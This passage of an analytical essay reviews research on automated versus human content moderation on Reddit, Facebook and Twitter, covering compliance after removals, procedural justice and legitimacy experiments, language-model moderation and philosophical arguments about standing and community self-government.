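Users who heard from bots had the highest compliance scores, 0.078 above those who heard from team accounts and 0.045 above those who heard from personal accounts. They also withdrew least, with an average withdrawal score 0.085 lower than after a team account's explanation and 0.072 lower than after a personal account's. Resistance was close to zero for the typical user in all three groups, and Zhou and colleagues advise caution about the small differences between them. They call the overall pattern an "impersonality advantage" and suggest that users take a bot's message as the application of a rule rather than as a personal judgement.

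Responses also varied by type of breach. Harmful or illegal content had the highest average withdrawal (0.145) and resistance (0.097) and the lowest compliance (0.765). Formatting mistakes had the lowest withdrawal (0.081) and the highest compliance (0.878). Bots did better than both kinds of human account in every category, with a small lead for formatting mistakes and a much larger one for harmful content.

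Zhou and colleagues also found that longer, more elaborate explanations were associated with more resistance, especially after serious breaches. The association was nearly five times as strong for harmful or illegal content (a slope of 0.90) as for account matters such as low karma (0.19). The researchers call this an "irony of effort" and suggest that a long justification makes the sanction seem more serious. But moderators may write more to the users who worry them most, and those users would be more likely to reoffend however long the message was.

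Warm messages that addressed the user as "you" were associated with less withdrawal but more resistance. If the messages caused both effects, a personal tone keeps people in the community but also gives them someone to argue with. The claims about shame and reactance would then need separate tests.

The results for team accounts are hard to reconcile with this view. A message signed by "the moderators" is also impersonal, and gives Tomas no Petra to resent. If impersonality helped, team accounts should do better than named individuals, but the users they moderated withdrew the most. Zhou and colleagues call this "institutional depersonalization" and propose that a team account seems neither clearly human nor clearly automated, so an appeal feels hopeless. They may be right, but they did not measure how users felt about appeals, and appealing to a bot hardly seems more promising. If they are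 right, bots help because they are visibly machines, and merely hiding a moderator's name may do harm.

### What the compliance score leaves out

Most users scored almost zero for resistance, so a compliance score is mostly one minus the withdrawal score. The finding that bots get more compliance is therefore largely the same as the finding that users withdraw less after hearing from bots.

The table applies the formulas to five versions of Tomas.

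| What Tomas does after the removal | Withdrawal | Resistance | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts as often, with no further removals | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Posts as often, with *r* = 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Posts half as often, with no further removals | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| Posts a tenth as often, with no further removals | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Posts as often, with *r* = 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.11 |

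Before the removal, one in five of Tomas's comments was abusive. If he continues at that rate and the moderators catch every abusive comment, he scores 0.93, the same as if he had reformed. If he reforms but posts half as often, he scores lower than if he had not reformed. The score does distinguish people who leave and people whose posts mostly get removed, but it barely shows whether someone who breaks a rule now and then, which is the ordinary case, has stopped.

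In the table, posting half as often corresponds to a drop of 0.09 for a user. The gap between bots and team accounts is a little smaller than that, at 0.078, and the gap between bots and personal accounts is about half of it. These differences matter on a large forum if the bots cause them.

Many of the users counted as compliant had never meant to break a rule. Over half of the bots' explanations concerned the user's account, which had too little karma, was unverified or was too new. For example, a user's first post might be removed because the account is two days old. A week later the account is old enough, so the next post stays up and the user is counted as compliant without having changed their behavior.

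### Bots and people do different work

Nobody assigned removals to bots or people at random. Moderators give software the cases it can handle and deal with the rest themselves. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) found a similar division of labour in Reddit's moderation logs, where 76.4% of bots' actions were removals, compared with 29.3% of human moderators' actions. Zhou and colleagues' counts show how different the explained removals were.

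| Reason for removal | Bots | Team accounts | Personal accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account matters | 55% | 18% | 15% |
| Formatting or structure | 18% | 16% | 14% |
| Rule or scope violations | 8% | 29% | 26% |
| Content quality | 5% | 17% | 16% |
| Spam or scams | 3% | 8% | 18% |
| Harmful or illegal content | 0.5% | 7% | 4% |

The columns do not add up to 100% because some explanations concerned reports by members or fell outside these categories.

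A difference like this can produce a gap in compliance even if users don't care who the enforcer is. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance averages 0.87 after removals for account and formatting matters and 0.80 after all others, whoever makes them. Such matters are the subject of 73% of the bots' explanations and 29% of the personal accounts'. The bots' average would then be higher by (0.73 − 0.29) × 0.07, or about 0.03, which is two-thirds of the gap Zhou and colleagues found between bots and personal accounts.

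Their breakdown by type of violation partly addresses this problem and supports the view. Bots got more compliance in every category, so the many low-karma removals can't be the whole explanation.

The cases within a category may still differ. "Harmful or illegal content" includes both copyright infringement and sexual material involving minors. If bots mostly catch the copyright cases and people mostly handle the sexual ones, the two groups of users already differed before moderation. The other categories could have a similar problem, because a bot can detect an overly long title, while it often takes a person to recognize a veiled advertisement.

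The communities also differ. Personal accounts explained removals of harmful content in 1,032 subreddits and bots did so in 302, so at least 730 of the 1,032 had no bot explanation to compare. Perhaps the subreddits that automate this work are larger or calmer, or are easier to keep posting in after a removal.

Bans could also distort the results. A moderator who removes something vile may ban its author from the community. If the posting counts include banned users, the formula scores them as having withdrawn, although they had no choice. Bans are presumably more common after serious breaches, and perhaps when a person has looked at the case. They might therefore explain part of the study's most striking result, the bots' larger lead on harmful content.

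Sorting enforcers by username is a smaller worry. It would count a human moderator called Talbot as a bot and a bot called Janitor as a human, but such errors usually make a difference between groups look smaller and seldom create one. It matters more that nobody asked users whether they thought they were dealing with a human or a bot. A human moderator who pastes in a stock paragraph may seem like software, and some users may not notice the account's name.

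Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their observational study cannot establish causes and that they did not measure reactance or any other feeling. The sample is so large that almost any difference would be statistically significant, but a large sample does not make the groups comparable. Their results fit the impersonality view, but they would also fit if bots on Reddit get the easier cases. Only an experiment that assigned the label at random could distinguish between these explanations.

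### Automated deletion on Facebook

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) provides better causal evidence that automated sanctions change behaviour. It covers 412 million public comments that 1.3 million adult American Facebook users wrote between June and August 2022. Cheng worked at Meta. A classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment, warned the user, and suspended them for a day if they had a recent earlier violation.

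Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared comments that scored just above Facebook's deletion threshold with comments that scored just below it. Comparing all users whose comments were deleted with other users would mislead, because people who write violent comments differ from people who don't. If the threshold were 0.80, a comment that scored 0.801 would be practically the same as one that scored 0.799, and so would the people who wrote them, but the software would be much more likely to delete the first. A sudden difference at the threshold in what those people did next would therefore be due to the deletion. This method is called a *regression discontinuity design*.

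The threshold did not settle every case. Facebook sometimes deleted a comment below it, for instance after a user reported it, and sometimes left up a comment above it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore used a "fuzzy" version of the method, which divides one jump by another:

effect of deletion = (jump in later breaches at the threshold) / (jump in the chance of deletion at the threshold)

Suppose that commenters just above the threshold go on to commit 0.06 fewer breaches each than those just below it, and that crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion from 20% to 70%. The estimated effect of a deletion is then 0.06 / 0.5, or 0.12 fewer breaches. This estimate applies only to borderline comments whose deletion depended on the threshold.

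The table shows the estimated effects per user. A "breach" is a later comment that Facebook hid or deleted, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| Users | Days afterwards | Change in breaches | Change in comments and posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time offenders | 7 | −0.12* | −4.6* |
| First-time offenders | 14 | −0.14* | −5.7* |
| First-time offenders | 21 | −0.20* | −4.0 |
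| First-time offenders | 28 | −0.19* | −2.0 |
| Repeat offenders | 7 | −0.11* | −3.4 |
| Repeat offenders | 28 | −0.28* | −9.8 |

First-time offenders just below the threshold averaged 0.23 breaches and 13 comments in the following week. Deletion therefore roughly halved their breaches and cut their commenting by about a third. The drop in commenting explains only part of the early fall in breaches, since breaches also fell as a share of comments, from about 1.8% to about 1.3%. Over four weeks the fall in breaches persisted, but the fall in commenting was no longer distinguishable from zero. This looks more like compliance than anything in the Reddit data, although the four-week estimate for commenting is imprecise and is consistent with a loss of as many as ten comments.

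None of this shows that a machine gets more compliance than a person. Just below the deletion threshold, the same software usually hid the comment, so users on both sides of the threshold were dealing with a machine. The experiment-like comparison is between deletion with a warning and hiding without one, so it measures the effect of a sanction. A human moderator who sent the same warning might have had the same effect, or a larger one. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that their results resemble those of an earlier study of moderation on ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit. They suggest that automated moderation may work as well as manual moderation, which is a weaker claim than that impersonality increases compliance.

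Some of the benefit had little to do with how anyone felt about the enforcer. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting one comment prevented about 0.95 later breaches, where similar threads just below the threshold averaged 1.5. When Horta Ribeiro and colleagues excluded the user whose comment was deleted, the reduction was still 0.88. The other people in the thread had received no warning and could not see that anything had been deleted. They probably behaved better because they had one less provocation to respond to. Software that deletes comments quickly and silently is well suited to producing this effect, whether or not users find it less insulting than a human moderator.

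The study counts only breaches that Facebook's systems caught or users reported, so someone who learned to phrase a threat so that the classifier missed it could look reformed. This weakness matters for any predictable enforcer. On a forum that relies on keyword rules, Tomas might notice which words get his comments deleted and use others. Petra would guess what he meant by the new words, but Automod's keyword rules can't do that.

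## The view that fair procedure matters more than the enforcer

Tom Tyler, a psychologist and law professor at Yale, argues that people obey an authority largely because they consider it legitimate, and that they judge its legitimacy mainly by whether its procedures are fair. If Tomas behaves only when a filter might catch him, he has a reason to learn to dodge it. He has less reason if he thinks the forum has a right to make rules and treated him decently when he broke one.

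Tyler's boldest claim is that fair procedure affects how people respond even when they lose. A convicted defendant who got a proper hearing should accept the verdict more readily than one whom the judge ignored, and should be more likely to obey the law afterwards. Researchers have reported this pattern in courts, mediation and encounters with the police.

This argument doesn't obviously require a human enforcer. If software gives Tomas reasons, treats other forum members the same way and lets him reply, he should come to obey it. If Petra deletes his comment without explanation, the fact that she is human should do little to make him obey her.

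### What fair procedure requires of software

According to *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, 2022), people judge procedures by four criteria: voice, neutrality, respect and trust. The Social Media Governance Initiative (SMGI), a research group at Yale Law School, has turned these criteria into advice for companies in *The Procedural Justice Framework for Tech Professionals*.

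*Voice* is the chance to put one's side of the story. SMGI argues that a text box provides this but an appeal button does not, and that people value the chance to explain themselves even when the decision stands. A keyword filter could collect Tomas's explanation but not use it, whereas a language model could take it into account, for example if he writes that he and the newcomer are old friends. A forum could also give members a voice earlier by asking them to comment on a new rule before it takes effect, which requires no sophisticated software.

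*Neutrality* means applying the rules consistently and being open about how. This should be the easiest criterion for software to meet, since it has no personal ties to users. But if moderators turn on a rule for only one faction, the software will enforce their bias. Users also judge neutrality by what they can see, and may feel wronged if their post is removed while a similar one from a bigger account stays up. SMGI recommends telling users which rule they broke and whether a person or software made the decision.

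*Respect* seems harder to provide. Many users describe platform enforcement as a black hole of automation, even though people may in fact have reviewed their cases. They say such impersonal treatment makes them feel disrespected, which is the opposite of what the impersonality view predicts.

*Trust*, in this sense, is the belief that an authority means well. SMGI gives the example of a parent who posts a photo of an unclothed child running through a sprinkler. A bare removal notice may seem like an accusation, and the parent may post the photo again. A respectful explanation that the rule protects children from predators will satisfy most parents.

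In 2018, advocates and academics launched the Santa Clara Principles, which cover part of fair procedure. *I Don't Have Faith in the Developers to Use My Feedback* (2026) summarises them as asking platforms to notify users of removals, state which rule the content broke and how, and offer a fair appeal. A platform could do most of that with form letters and still leave users feeling disrespected.

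In a review of recent studies, Katsaros, Kim and Tyler conclude that designers can build a hearing, an explanation and respectful treatment into automated decisions. They accept that these elements of procedural justice seem to conflict with heavy automation, but do not consider the conflict inherent.

Tyler's own account of why procedure matters makes this less certain. He argues that fair treatment shows people that they belong to a group and have standing in it. Katsaros and Tyler concede in their Twitter study that treatment by outsiders doesn't have this meaning, and that people dealing with outsiders care more about the outcome. A polite automated message may therefore work on Tomas only if he takes it as coming from fellow cyclists. If so, the procedural view relies partly on the view that compliance depends on the speaker.

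### Experiments on who should decide

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed each of 93 American Facebook users four moderation decisions about real posts that might count as hate speech, misinformation or incitement to violence. Participants read that a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users had removed the post or left it up. The researchers had actually picked both the decision and the decision-maker at random.

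Participants then answered five questions, each on a five-point scale, about their satisfaction with the decision, their trust in the process, its fairness, whether Facebook should keep using it, and whether it should have the authority to decide. The total score runs from 5 to 25.

Expert panels did best, although Pan and colleagues had expected juries to do best because they are democratic and independent of the platform. The table shows how much each change added to perceived legitimacy.

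| Change | Points added | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel instead of algorithm | 1.8 | Yes |
| Expert panel instead of user jury | 1.7 | Yes |
| Expert panel instead of contractor | 1.0 | No |
| Contractor instead of algorithm | 0.8 | No |
| One step more agreement with the decision, on a five-point scale | 1.9 | Yes |

Participants' belief that the algorithm was impartial did little to make it seem legitimate. When they compared the four processes, 51% called the algorithm the most impartial, but 34% called it the least trustworthy, about as many as chose the contractor. Those who distrusted it complained that it performed badly or lacked human understanding. Even some of its supporters said they would trust it only if there were human checks or a right of appeal to a person.

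Whether people prefer contractors to algorithms remains open. The standard error of that comparison was 0.6 points, so the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 1.7 points or more (2.8 × 0.6).

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked a nationally representative sample of 3,000 Americans to rate hypothetical bodies that would decide whether content was harmfully misleading. Respondents also favoured experts, rating them above both an algorithm and a basic jury of laypeople. Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did, but still preferred them to a basic jury.

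Lay juries were more legitimate when they were larger, politically balanced or nationally representative, when jurors needed relevant knowledge, and when they discussed the case. The best-designed juries were about as legitimate as expert panels. These results support the procedural view better than the experts' lead does, because discussion improves the procedure without changing who decides, although the knowledge requirement does change that.

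Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Common sense or censorship*, found no general preference for human moderators. In April 2020 they showed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal a post containing either profanity or hate speech, followed by a notice that a moderator had removed it. The moderator was either a named person, such as John, or an algorithm called ModerHate. The notice either gave no specific reason, linked to the community guidelines, or named the offence.

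When a profane post was removed without a specific reason, legitimacy ratings for the human and the algorithm differed by only 0.02 points on a seven-point scale (standard error 0.10), so a real difference of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. Trust and fairness ratings were also about the same. The human did no better relative to the algorithm when the post was hate speech, although Gonçalves and colleagues had expected people to want human judgement there.

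Giving reasons helped less than the procedural view would predict. Naming the offence made the algorithm seem 0.41 points more transparent but did not make it seem fairer, more legitimate or more trustworthy. Linking to the guidelines reduced trust in the algorithm by 0.26 points and the perceived fairness of its decision by 0.28. Perhaps a link seems dismissive. But these participants were bystanders who had just read an obviously offensive post, so they hardly needed an explanation for its removal.

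The evidence for voice is better. *When AI moderates online content* found that people trusted AI moderation as much as human moderation, and that letting users give feedback to the algorithm increased their trust by giving them a greater sense of agency. Both this experiment and the one by Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that many people will accept a machine as a moderator, though the rankings by Pan and by Martel suggest that they would still prefer experts.

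### When people dislike the decision

In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the legitimacy of a decision depended much more on how strongly participants agreed with it than on who made it. One step more agreement raised legitimacy slightly more than replacing an algorithm with a panel of experts did. Moving from the strongest disagreement to the strongest agreement raised it by about 7.4 points, and agreement alone accounted for roughly 27% of the variation in legitimacy.

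The study's design may have enlarged this effect. The researchers looked for posts that divided people, and one of their five questions was about satisfaction with the decision. But the results were consistent when they analysed each question separately, so the satisfaction question can't be the whole explanation.

The finding fits poorly with Tyler's theory, which holds that fair procedure matters most to people who dislike the result. If expert panels softened disappointment, agreement with a decision should have made less difference to its perceived legitimacy when experts decided, but Pan and colleagues found no sign of this.

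People also seem to judge a procedure's fairness by its outcome. Participants in Gonçalves and colleagues' study rated the removal *process* as 0.5 to 0.8 points fairer for hate speech than for profanity, depending on the country, although the process was identical. If Tomas thinks his comment was harmless, he may conclude that the moderators never considered it properly, even if they did.

The result that fits the procedural view least comes from *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation*, a pre-registered survey experiment with 304 TikTok users in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan. The experiment varied who made the decision (an algorithm, human moderators, a government agency or a civil society group) and whether users could contest it. Agreement with the outcome was the most consistent influence on perceived legitimacy in both countries. The decision-maker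 and the right to contest had little direct effect.

The right to contest did matter in combination with the other factors. Legitimacy was highest when users could contest an algorithm's decision and agreed with it, and significantly lower when they could contest it but disagreed. So the option to appeal did least for legitimacy among the people it was meant to help, perhaps because it reminds them that the decision might be wrong. But the experiment measured reactions to the offer of an appeal, and people who have had a hearing might feel differently.

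Defenders of the procedural view can reply that most of these participants had nothing at stake. Katsaros and colleagues instead surveyed Twitter users who had broken rules on hateful conduct, abuse or self-harm within the previous 30 days. Twitter had made each of them acknowledge the violation and delete the tweet before they could use the site again. Of the 186,405 users who saw the invitation, 10,487 started the survey.

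Users answered seven questions about procedural justice, such as whether Twitter had explained its decision, considered their point of view and treated everyone the same. They also answered questions about whether they agreed with the decision and whether the process was fair overall. The combined procedural score predicted overall fairness more strongly than agreement did (standardised coefficients of 0.52 and 0.35). A user who scored one standard deviation higher on procedure rated overall fairness 0.52 standard deviations higher, other things being equal.

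Of the individual elements, respect correlated most strongly with overall fairness (0.64), although nobody from Twitter had dealt with these users directly. Having had a chance to give their point of view correlated least (0.42). If these correlations reflect causes, rewriting a curt notice might do more good than adding an appeal form.

Procedure's lead over agreement is less impressive than it looks. A score based on seven questions usually measures an attitude more reliably than a single question does, so its correlations tend to be stronger. The overall question also asked about the process, which made it closer to the procedural questions than to the one about the decision. A user who is angry with Twitter will also probably rate it low on every question.

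A better reply is that surveys about single decisions miss the kind of legitimacy that matters. The political scientist James Gibson, whose measures Pan and colleagues adapted, emphasises "diffuse support", the accumulated goodwill towards an institution that helps people tolerate decisions they dislike. The US Supreme Court had enough of this support to decide the disputed 2000 presidential election without a measurable loss of standing. Participants in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) similarly thought that users can regard a policy they dislike as legitimate if they believe the platform made and enforced it fairly.

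People who have just read two sentences about an imaginary jury have no accumulated goodwill towards it, but the same may be true of many users and their platform. Courts inherit some of their legitimacy from the state, as Katsaros and colleagues acknowledge, and a company may be unable to reproduce that legitimacy. An established cycling forum, whose members know one another and have seen years of decisions, may have a better chance.

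### Whether fairness changes behaviour

Users might think well of an enforcer and still break its rules. To show that perceived legitimacy causes compliance, researchers would need to make a procedure fairer for randomly chosen users, confirm that those users came to see the enforcer as more legitimate, and show that this change in perception explained their later behaviour.

Katsaros and colleagues had records of their respondents' behaviour over the following 90 days, during which 22% broke the rules again. Users who had felt more fairly treated were less likely to reoffend, with a standardised coefficient of −0.05. Because reoffending is a yes-or-no outcome, its standard deviation is √(0.22 × 0.78), or 0.41. A user who rated the process one standard deviation fairer was therefore about 0.05 × 0.41, or two percentage points, less likely to reoffend. The study's diagram gives a coefficient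 of −0.07, which would make the difference three points.

Past breaches predicted reoffending about twice as strongly as perceived fairness did, and the whole model explained only 3% of the variation. The link between perceived fairness and reoffending may not be causal, since someone who respects rules in general may both rate enforcement as fair and avoid breaking the rules again. Twitter helped with the study, and one of its authors, Tracey Meares, had advised the company, according to Twitter's *What procedural justice taught us about fairness*. Even so, the reported effect is modest, and the authors say they cannot establish causes.

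An experiment on Facebook comes closer. As SMGI describes it, researchers taught a randomly chosen group of users about the platform's rules in the week after Facebook removed one of their posts. Those users followed the rules slightly more afterwards and submitted fewer appeals. The teaching may have made Facebook seem fairer, but it also told people what the rules were. A quarter of the rule-breakers in the Twitter survey did not know or were not sure that Twitter had any rules, and a third said they had thought their tweet was appropriate. Such people might comply once they know the rules, whatever they think of the platform.

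The same uncertainty applies to *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2019). Matias worked with r/science, a subreddit that had 13.5 million subscribers at the time, and the experiment covered 2,190 discussions in August and September 2016. Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* prints the message that Matias tested at the top of discussions. The message listed the kinds of comment that moderators would remove, including jokes, abuse and medical advice, and ended, "Our 1,200 moderators encourage respectful discussion."

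The message increased compliance among newcomers, and participation also rose, so it did not reduce breaches merely by driving people away. But it combined information about the rules, a threat of removal and evidence that many people cared about the standard. The title of Matias's paper attributes the effect to social norms, and a bare list of rules from a well-regarded community might work for the same reason, even if nobody had been given a hearing.

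Explanations after a removal also seem to help. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert studied a sample of 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who got an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. They estimated, according to SMGI, that explaining every removal could cut the likelihood of further removals by 20%. Explanations in a full comment did better than short tags, but Zhou and colleagues found that longer explanations on Reddit were associated with more resistance. Both studies are observational, so neither establishes that the explanations caused these differences.

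Jhaver and colleagues found no difference between explanations from bots and those from people. The procedural view predicts this result, since the user gets a reason either way. The result is hard to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' finding that users responded better to bots, although the two studies measured different things.

Only one of these field experiments tried to vary legitimacy itself. In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues found 4,327 Twitter users who regularly used hateful language and followed one of 27 accounts that Twitter had just suspended. They randomly assigned these users to a control group or to one of six warnings. Each warning said that someone the user followed had lost their account over hateful language and that the same could happen to the user. Two of the warnings differed in how legitimate they were meant to sound, two in how credible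 they were meant to sound, and two in how much they made the user seem to lose by being suspended.

On average, a warning reduced the hateful share of a user's tweets by 0.007 in the following week, a 10% reduction from a starting level of about 0.07. For someone who tweets eight times a day, the sample average, that means about 0.4 fewer hateful tweets that week.

The warning meant to sound most legitimate began by granting that the user had "every right to express yourself". It reduced hate speech the most, by 15 to 20%, according to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021), but the effect of the warnings had faded a month later. Yildirim and colleagues say they have no strong evidence that the more legitimate wording worked better than the less legitimate one. Because the warnings came from accounts with about 100 followers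 and no power to suspend anybody, the experiment tested the effect of politeness from a stranger and is limited evidence about whether an authority should be fair.

Nobody seems to have shown the whole sequence online, in which fairer procedure makes enforcement seem more legitimate and people therefore comply more. There is good evidence that telling people the rules reduces breaches, and weaker evidence that explaining removals does. Legitimacy could produce some of these benefits, but so could knowledge of the rules, fear of punishment and awareness of other people's standards.

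### Huang's case for judging language models by legitimacy

Platforms usually judge a moderation system by its accuracy, the share of cases it decides correctly. Huang (2024) argues in *Content Moderation by LLM* that language models should instead be judged by their legitimacy, of which accuracy is only one part. Accuracy requires a right answer, which some cases may not have. Even the US Supreme Court, which has months to consider each case, had dissents in 26 of its 43 free-speech decisions over the two decades to June 2024.

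Huang therefore separates easy cases from hard ones. In an easy case, such as obvious spam, users want a correct, quick and transparent decision. A case is hard if the facts or context are unclear, if the rule is vague, if two rules conflict, or if following a rule's wording would defeat its purpose. For example, an American may take "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch reader may recognise it as a wartime slur. Huang argues that in hard cases platforms owe users a reasoned justification and a chance to participate.

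On this view, language models are most useful for sorting hard cases from easy ones, explaining decisions, giving human reviewers background and talking to users who want to object, while experts should still decide the hard cases. Huang also thought language models were too slow and expensive to replace older software in easy cases, but that advice is quickly becoming outdated now that Meta is moving much of its review work to language models.

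Huang hopes that in hard cases, the losers will accept a decision if the process was good. Pan and colleagues looked for posts that divided people, so their posts were hard cases almost by definition, and agreement with the outcome mattered more than any difference between decision-makers. Huang could fairly answer that the study's participants never received a justification or had a chance to take part in the process.

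A more serious objection is that language models can make bad decisions look legitimate. Huang acknowledges that the models' explanations may contain bias or invented facts, but says they can still be convincing and leave users generally satisfied. Huang also cites research suggesting that a model that struggles to judge a subtle case can still explain it well once a human supplies the verdict, and sees this as a way to save experts' time.

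But an explanation written to fit a verdict may not give the real reason for it. Suppose Petra removes Tomas's comment because she dislikes him, then asks a model to justify the removal. It writes three courteous paragraphs about the rule on threats, and Tomas may well accept them. He now perceives the removal as more legitimate, but its normative legitimacy is as low as before.

Huang's partial answer is that justifications must adequately address the facts, the rule and the user's concerns, and that users must be able to contest them. Human judges may also decide first and find their reasons afterwards. But users seldom contest a decision they find convincing. In the Facebook experiment, teaching people the rules reduced appeals, which is good unless some of the people who didn't appeal had a case.

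A platform could test for this problem by giving the model the same comment twice, once with the verdict "remove" and once with "keep", and asking it to justify each one. If users find both justifications equally convincing, their satisfaction is not evidence that either decision was right.

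## The view that people must answer for enforcement

A language model can remove a user's comment and send a courteous explanation without anyone on the forum having decided anything. People who think that some identifiable person must answer for each sanction object to this, even if the explanation is accurate and the comment deserved to be removed. Their claim is about normative legitimacy, so surveys in which users say they are satisfied can't refute it.

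Two arguments support the view. One is about who may blame whom, and the other is about who makes a community's norms.

### Standing to blame

Philosophers use the word *standing* for whatever entitles a person to blame someone. A critic can lack standing even when the accusation is true. In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), G. A. Cohen argues that critics can lose standing by having done the same thing or by sharing responsibility for what the other person did. If Petra often abuses newcomers herself, Tomas can object to her blaming him without denying that he was abusive.

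Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) offers an account of where standing comes from. Darwall treats blame as a demand that one person addresses to another, and thinks it makes sense only between people who are accountable to each other. A cyclist who blames Tomas accepts that the same norm binds her, that he may answer her, and that he could make the same demand of her.

Someone who applies this to moderation software would argue as follows:

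1. Blame presupposes a blamer who is bound by the norm and can be answered back.
2. The software is not bound by the forum's rule against abuse. It owes the newcomer no respect, and it would make little sense to demand an apology from it if it posted abuse itself.
3. The software therefore cannot blame Tomas, whatever words it sends him.

P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) helps explain why this might matter. Strawson contrasts resentment, which people feel towards those they treat as fellow participants, with an "objective attitude" towards someone who is to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". People who favour impersonal enforcement count it as an advantage that Automod doesn't resent Tomas. On Strawson's account there is also a drawback, because the forum has begun to manage Tomas instead of dealing with him as a member.

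A keyword filter can't respond to Tomas's reply, but a language model can read it, admit a mistake and restore his comment. *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared five Reddit communities with similar ones on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. When someone challenged a comment, its author returned to the exchange 40.9% of the time on Reddit and 1.2% of the time on Moltbook. The few agents that did return often made a real correction, and a controlled test suggested that the platform's design caused the low return rate, since agents have to see criticism before they can respond to it. These agents were ordinary posters rather than moderators, and a forum could easily make its moderation software read every reply.

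Defenders of the argument can grant that software could learn to reply well. They would say that being answerable also means having something to lose. If Petra falsely accuses Tomas of making a threat, she may owe him an apology and lose the other members' trust, but software that made the same accusation would lose nothing.

A different objection is that most automated sanctions don't blame anyone. Joel Feinberg's *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965) distinguishes punishment, which expresses condemnation, from mere penalties such as parking tickets. A bot that removes a post because the account is too new imposes a mere penalty and needs no standing to do so. Most of the bot explanations in Zhou and colleagues' Reddit data were about such account matters. The argument about standing applies much better to counterspeech. An account that tells a user he is hurting real people is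 reproaching him, and if the account is a machine, the reproach implies standing it doesn't have. Standing may therefore limit what software should say to users more than what it should do to their posts.

Some philosophers doubt that standing matters as much as others claim, even among people. Macalester Bell argues in *The Standing to Blame: A Critique* (2013) that a critic who fails the usual tests of standing can still blame appropriately, partly because blame can educate and motivate the person who hears it. A machine's rebuke might educate Tomas too, but Bell defends flawed human critics, who are at least bound by the norms they invoke.

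### Enforcement as self-government

The other argument is that a rule doesn't settle how it applies. The cycling forum bans "abuse", but that doesn't tell members whether a joke about running someone off the road counts. They find out when Petra removes one, somebody objects, and the moderators uphold or reverse the removal. After a dozen such disputes, the forum has a norm that nobody wrote down. If software decides every case before anyone can argue about it, the software determines what the written rule means in practice, instead of the members.

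Joseph Seering and colleagues interviewed 56 volunteer moderators on Twitch, Reddit and Facebook for *Moderator engagement and community development in the age of algorithms* (2019) and found that moderators often changed their rules in response to unforeseen incidents. Elinor Ostrom reached a related conclusion about offline communities in *Governing the Commons* (1990), a study of people who had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations. In the arrangements that lasted, most people affected by the rules could help change them, and the monitors were users themselves or accountable to users.

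Philosophers have made similar arguments about automated power in general. John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) warns that algorithms can make it harder for people to take part in public decisions and understand them, even when the decisions get better. Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that members of a community must be able to tell whether the powerful are acting legitimately and with proper authority. He concludes that the powerful must be able to explain to the community as a whole both their decisions and the software they use.

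Lazar's condition requires more than the procedural view's advice to give each user a good explanation. A polite private message to Tomas won't reveal that the moderators enforce a rule against only one faction. Members could discover that only by comparing many cases.

*Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) describes AskHistorians, a subreddit where experts answer questions about history. Gilbert studies online communities and moderates the subreddit. The moderators remove every answer that isn't in-depth, including jokes, links and short answers, because Reddit's voting system favours early posts and a good answer takes time to write. A polite, correct, one-line answer would be welcome almost anywhere else on Reddit, so a model that had learned what people generally consider a good comment would get this rule wrong. Gilbert's own argument is about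 trust and human connection. She says readers can rely on the answers because experts have reviewed them, and that since late 2022 the moderators have also had to judge whether a human wrote them.

The self-government argument is weak for the many forums whose members govern very little. They don't usually elect the moderators, and they may never see a removal, let alone dispute it. Where a few volunteers make the rules in private, automation takes control of the norms from those volunteers, and the other members lose much less. The argument is strongest for communities that discuss their rules openly and sometimes change them.

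### Delegates, tired volunteers and biased moderators

Defenders of automation can reply that software acts as its community's delegate. A speed camera doesn't need to be bound by the speed limit or able to blame a driver. It records a speed, and a public authority sends the fine and defends it in court. If moderators choose the rules and take responsibility for the results, their software could play the same role as the camera.

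This reply fits Joseph Raz's argument in *Authority, Law and Morality* (1985) that a directive can bind people only if it is, or is presented as, *someone's* view of how they should behave. Moderators can meet this condition by adopting the software's decisions as their own.

However, the camera only compares a measurement with a number that people chose, while deciding whether Tomas made a threat takes judgement. If software makes that decision and moderators never look at the result, they can hardly call the decision their own. Delegation is more convincing if moderators can see what the software did (as the logs in Rules Hub allow), reverse it, and accept criticism for it. On Facebook, the software is the company's delegate, and it is harder to say that users authorised anything.

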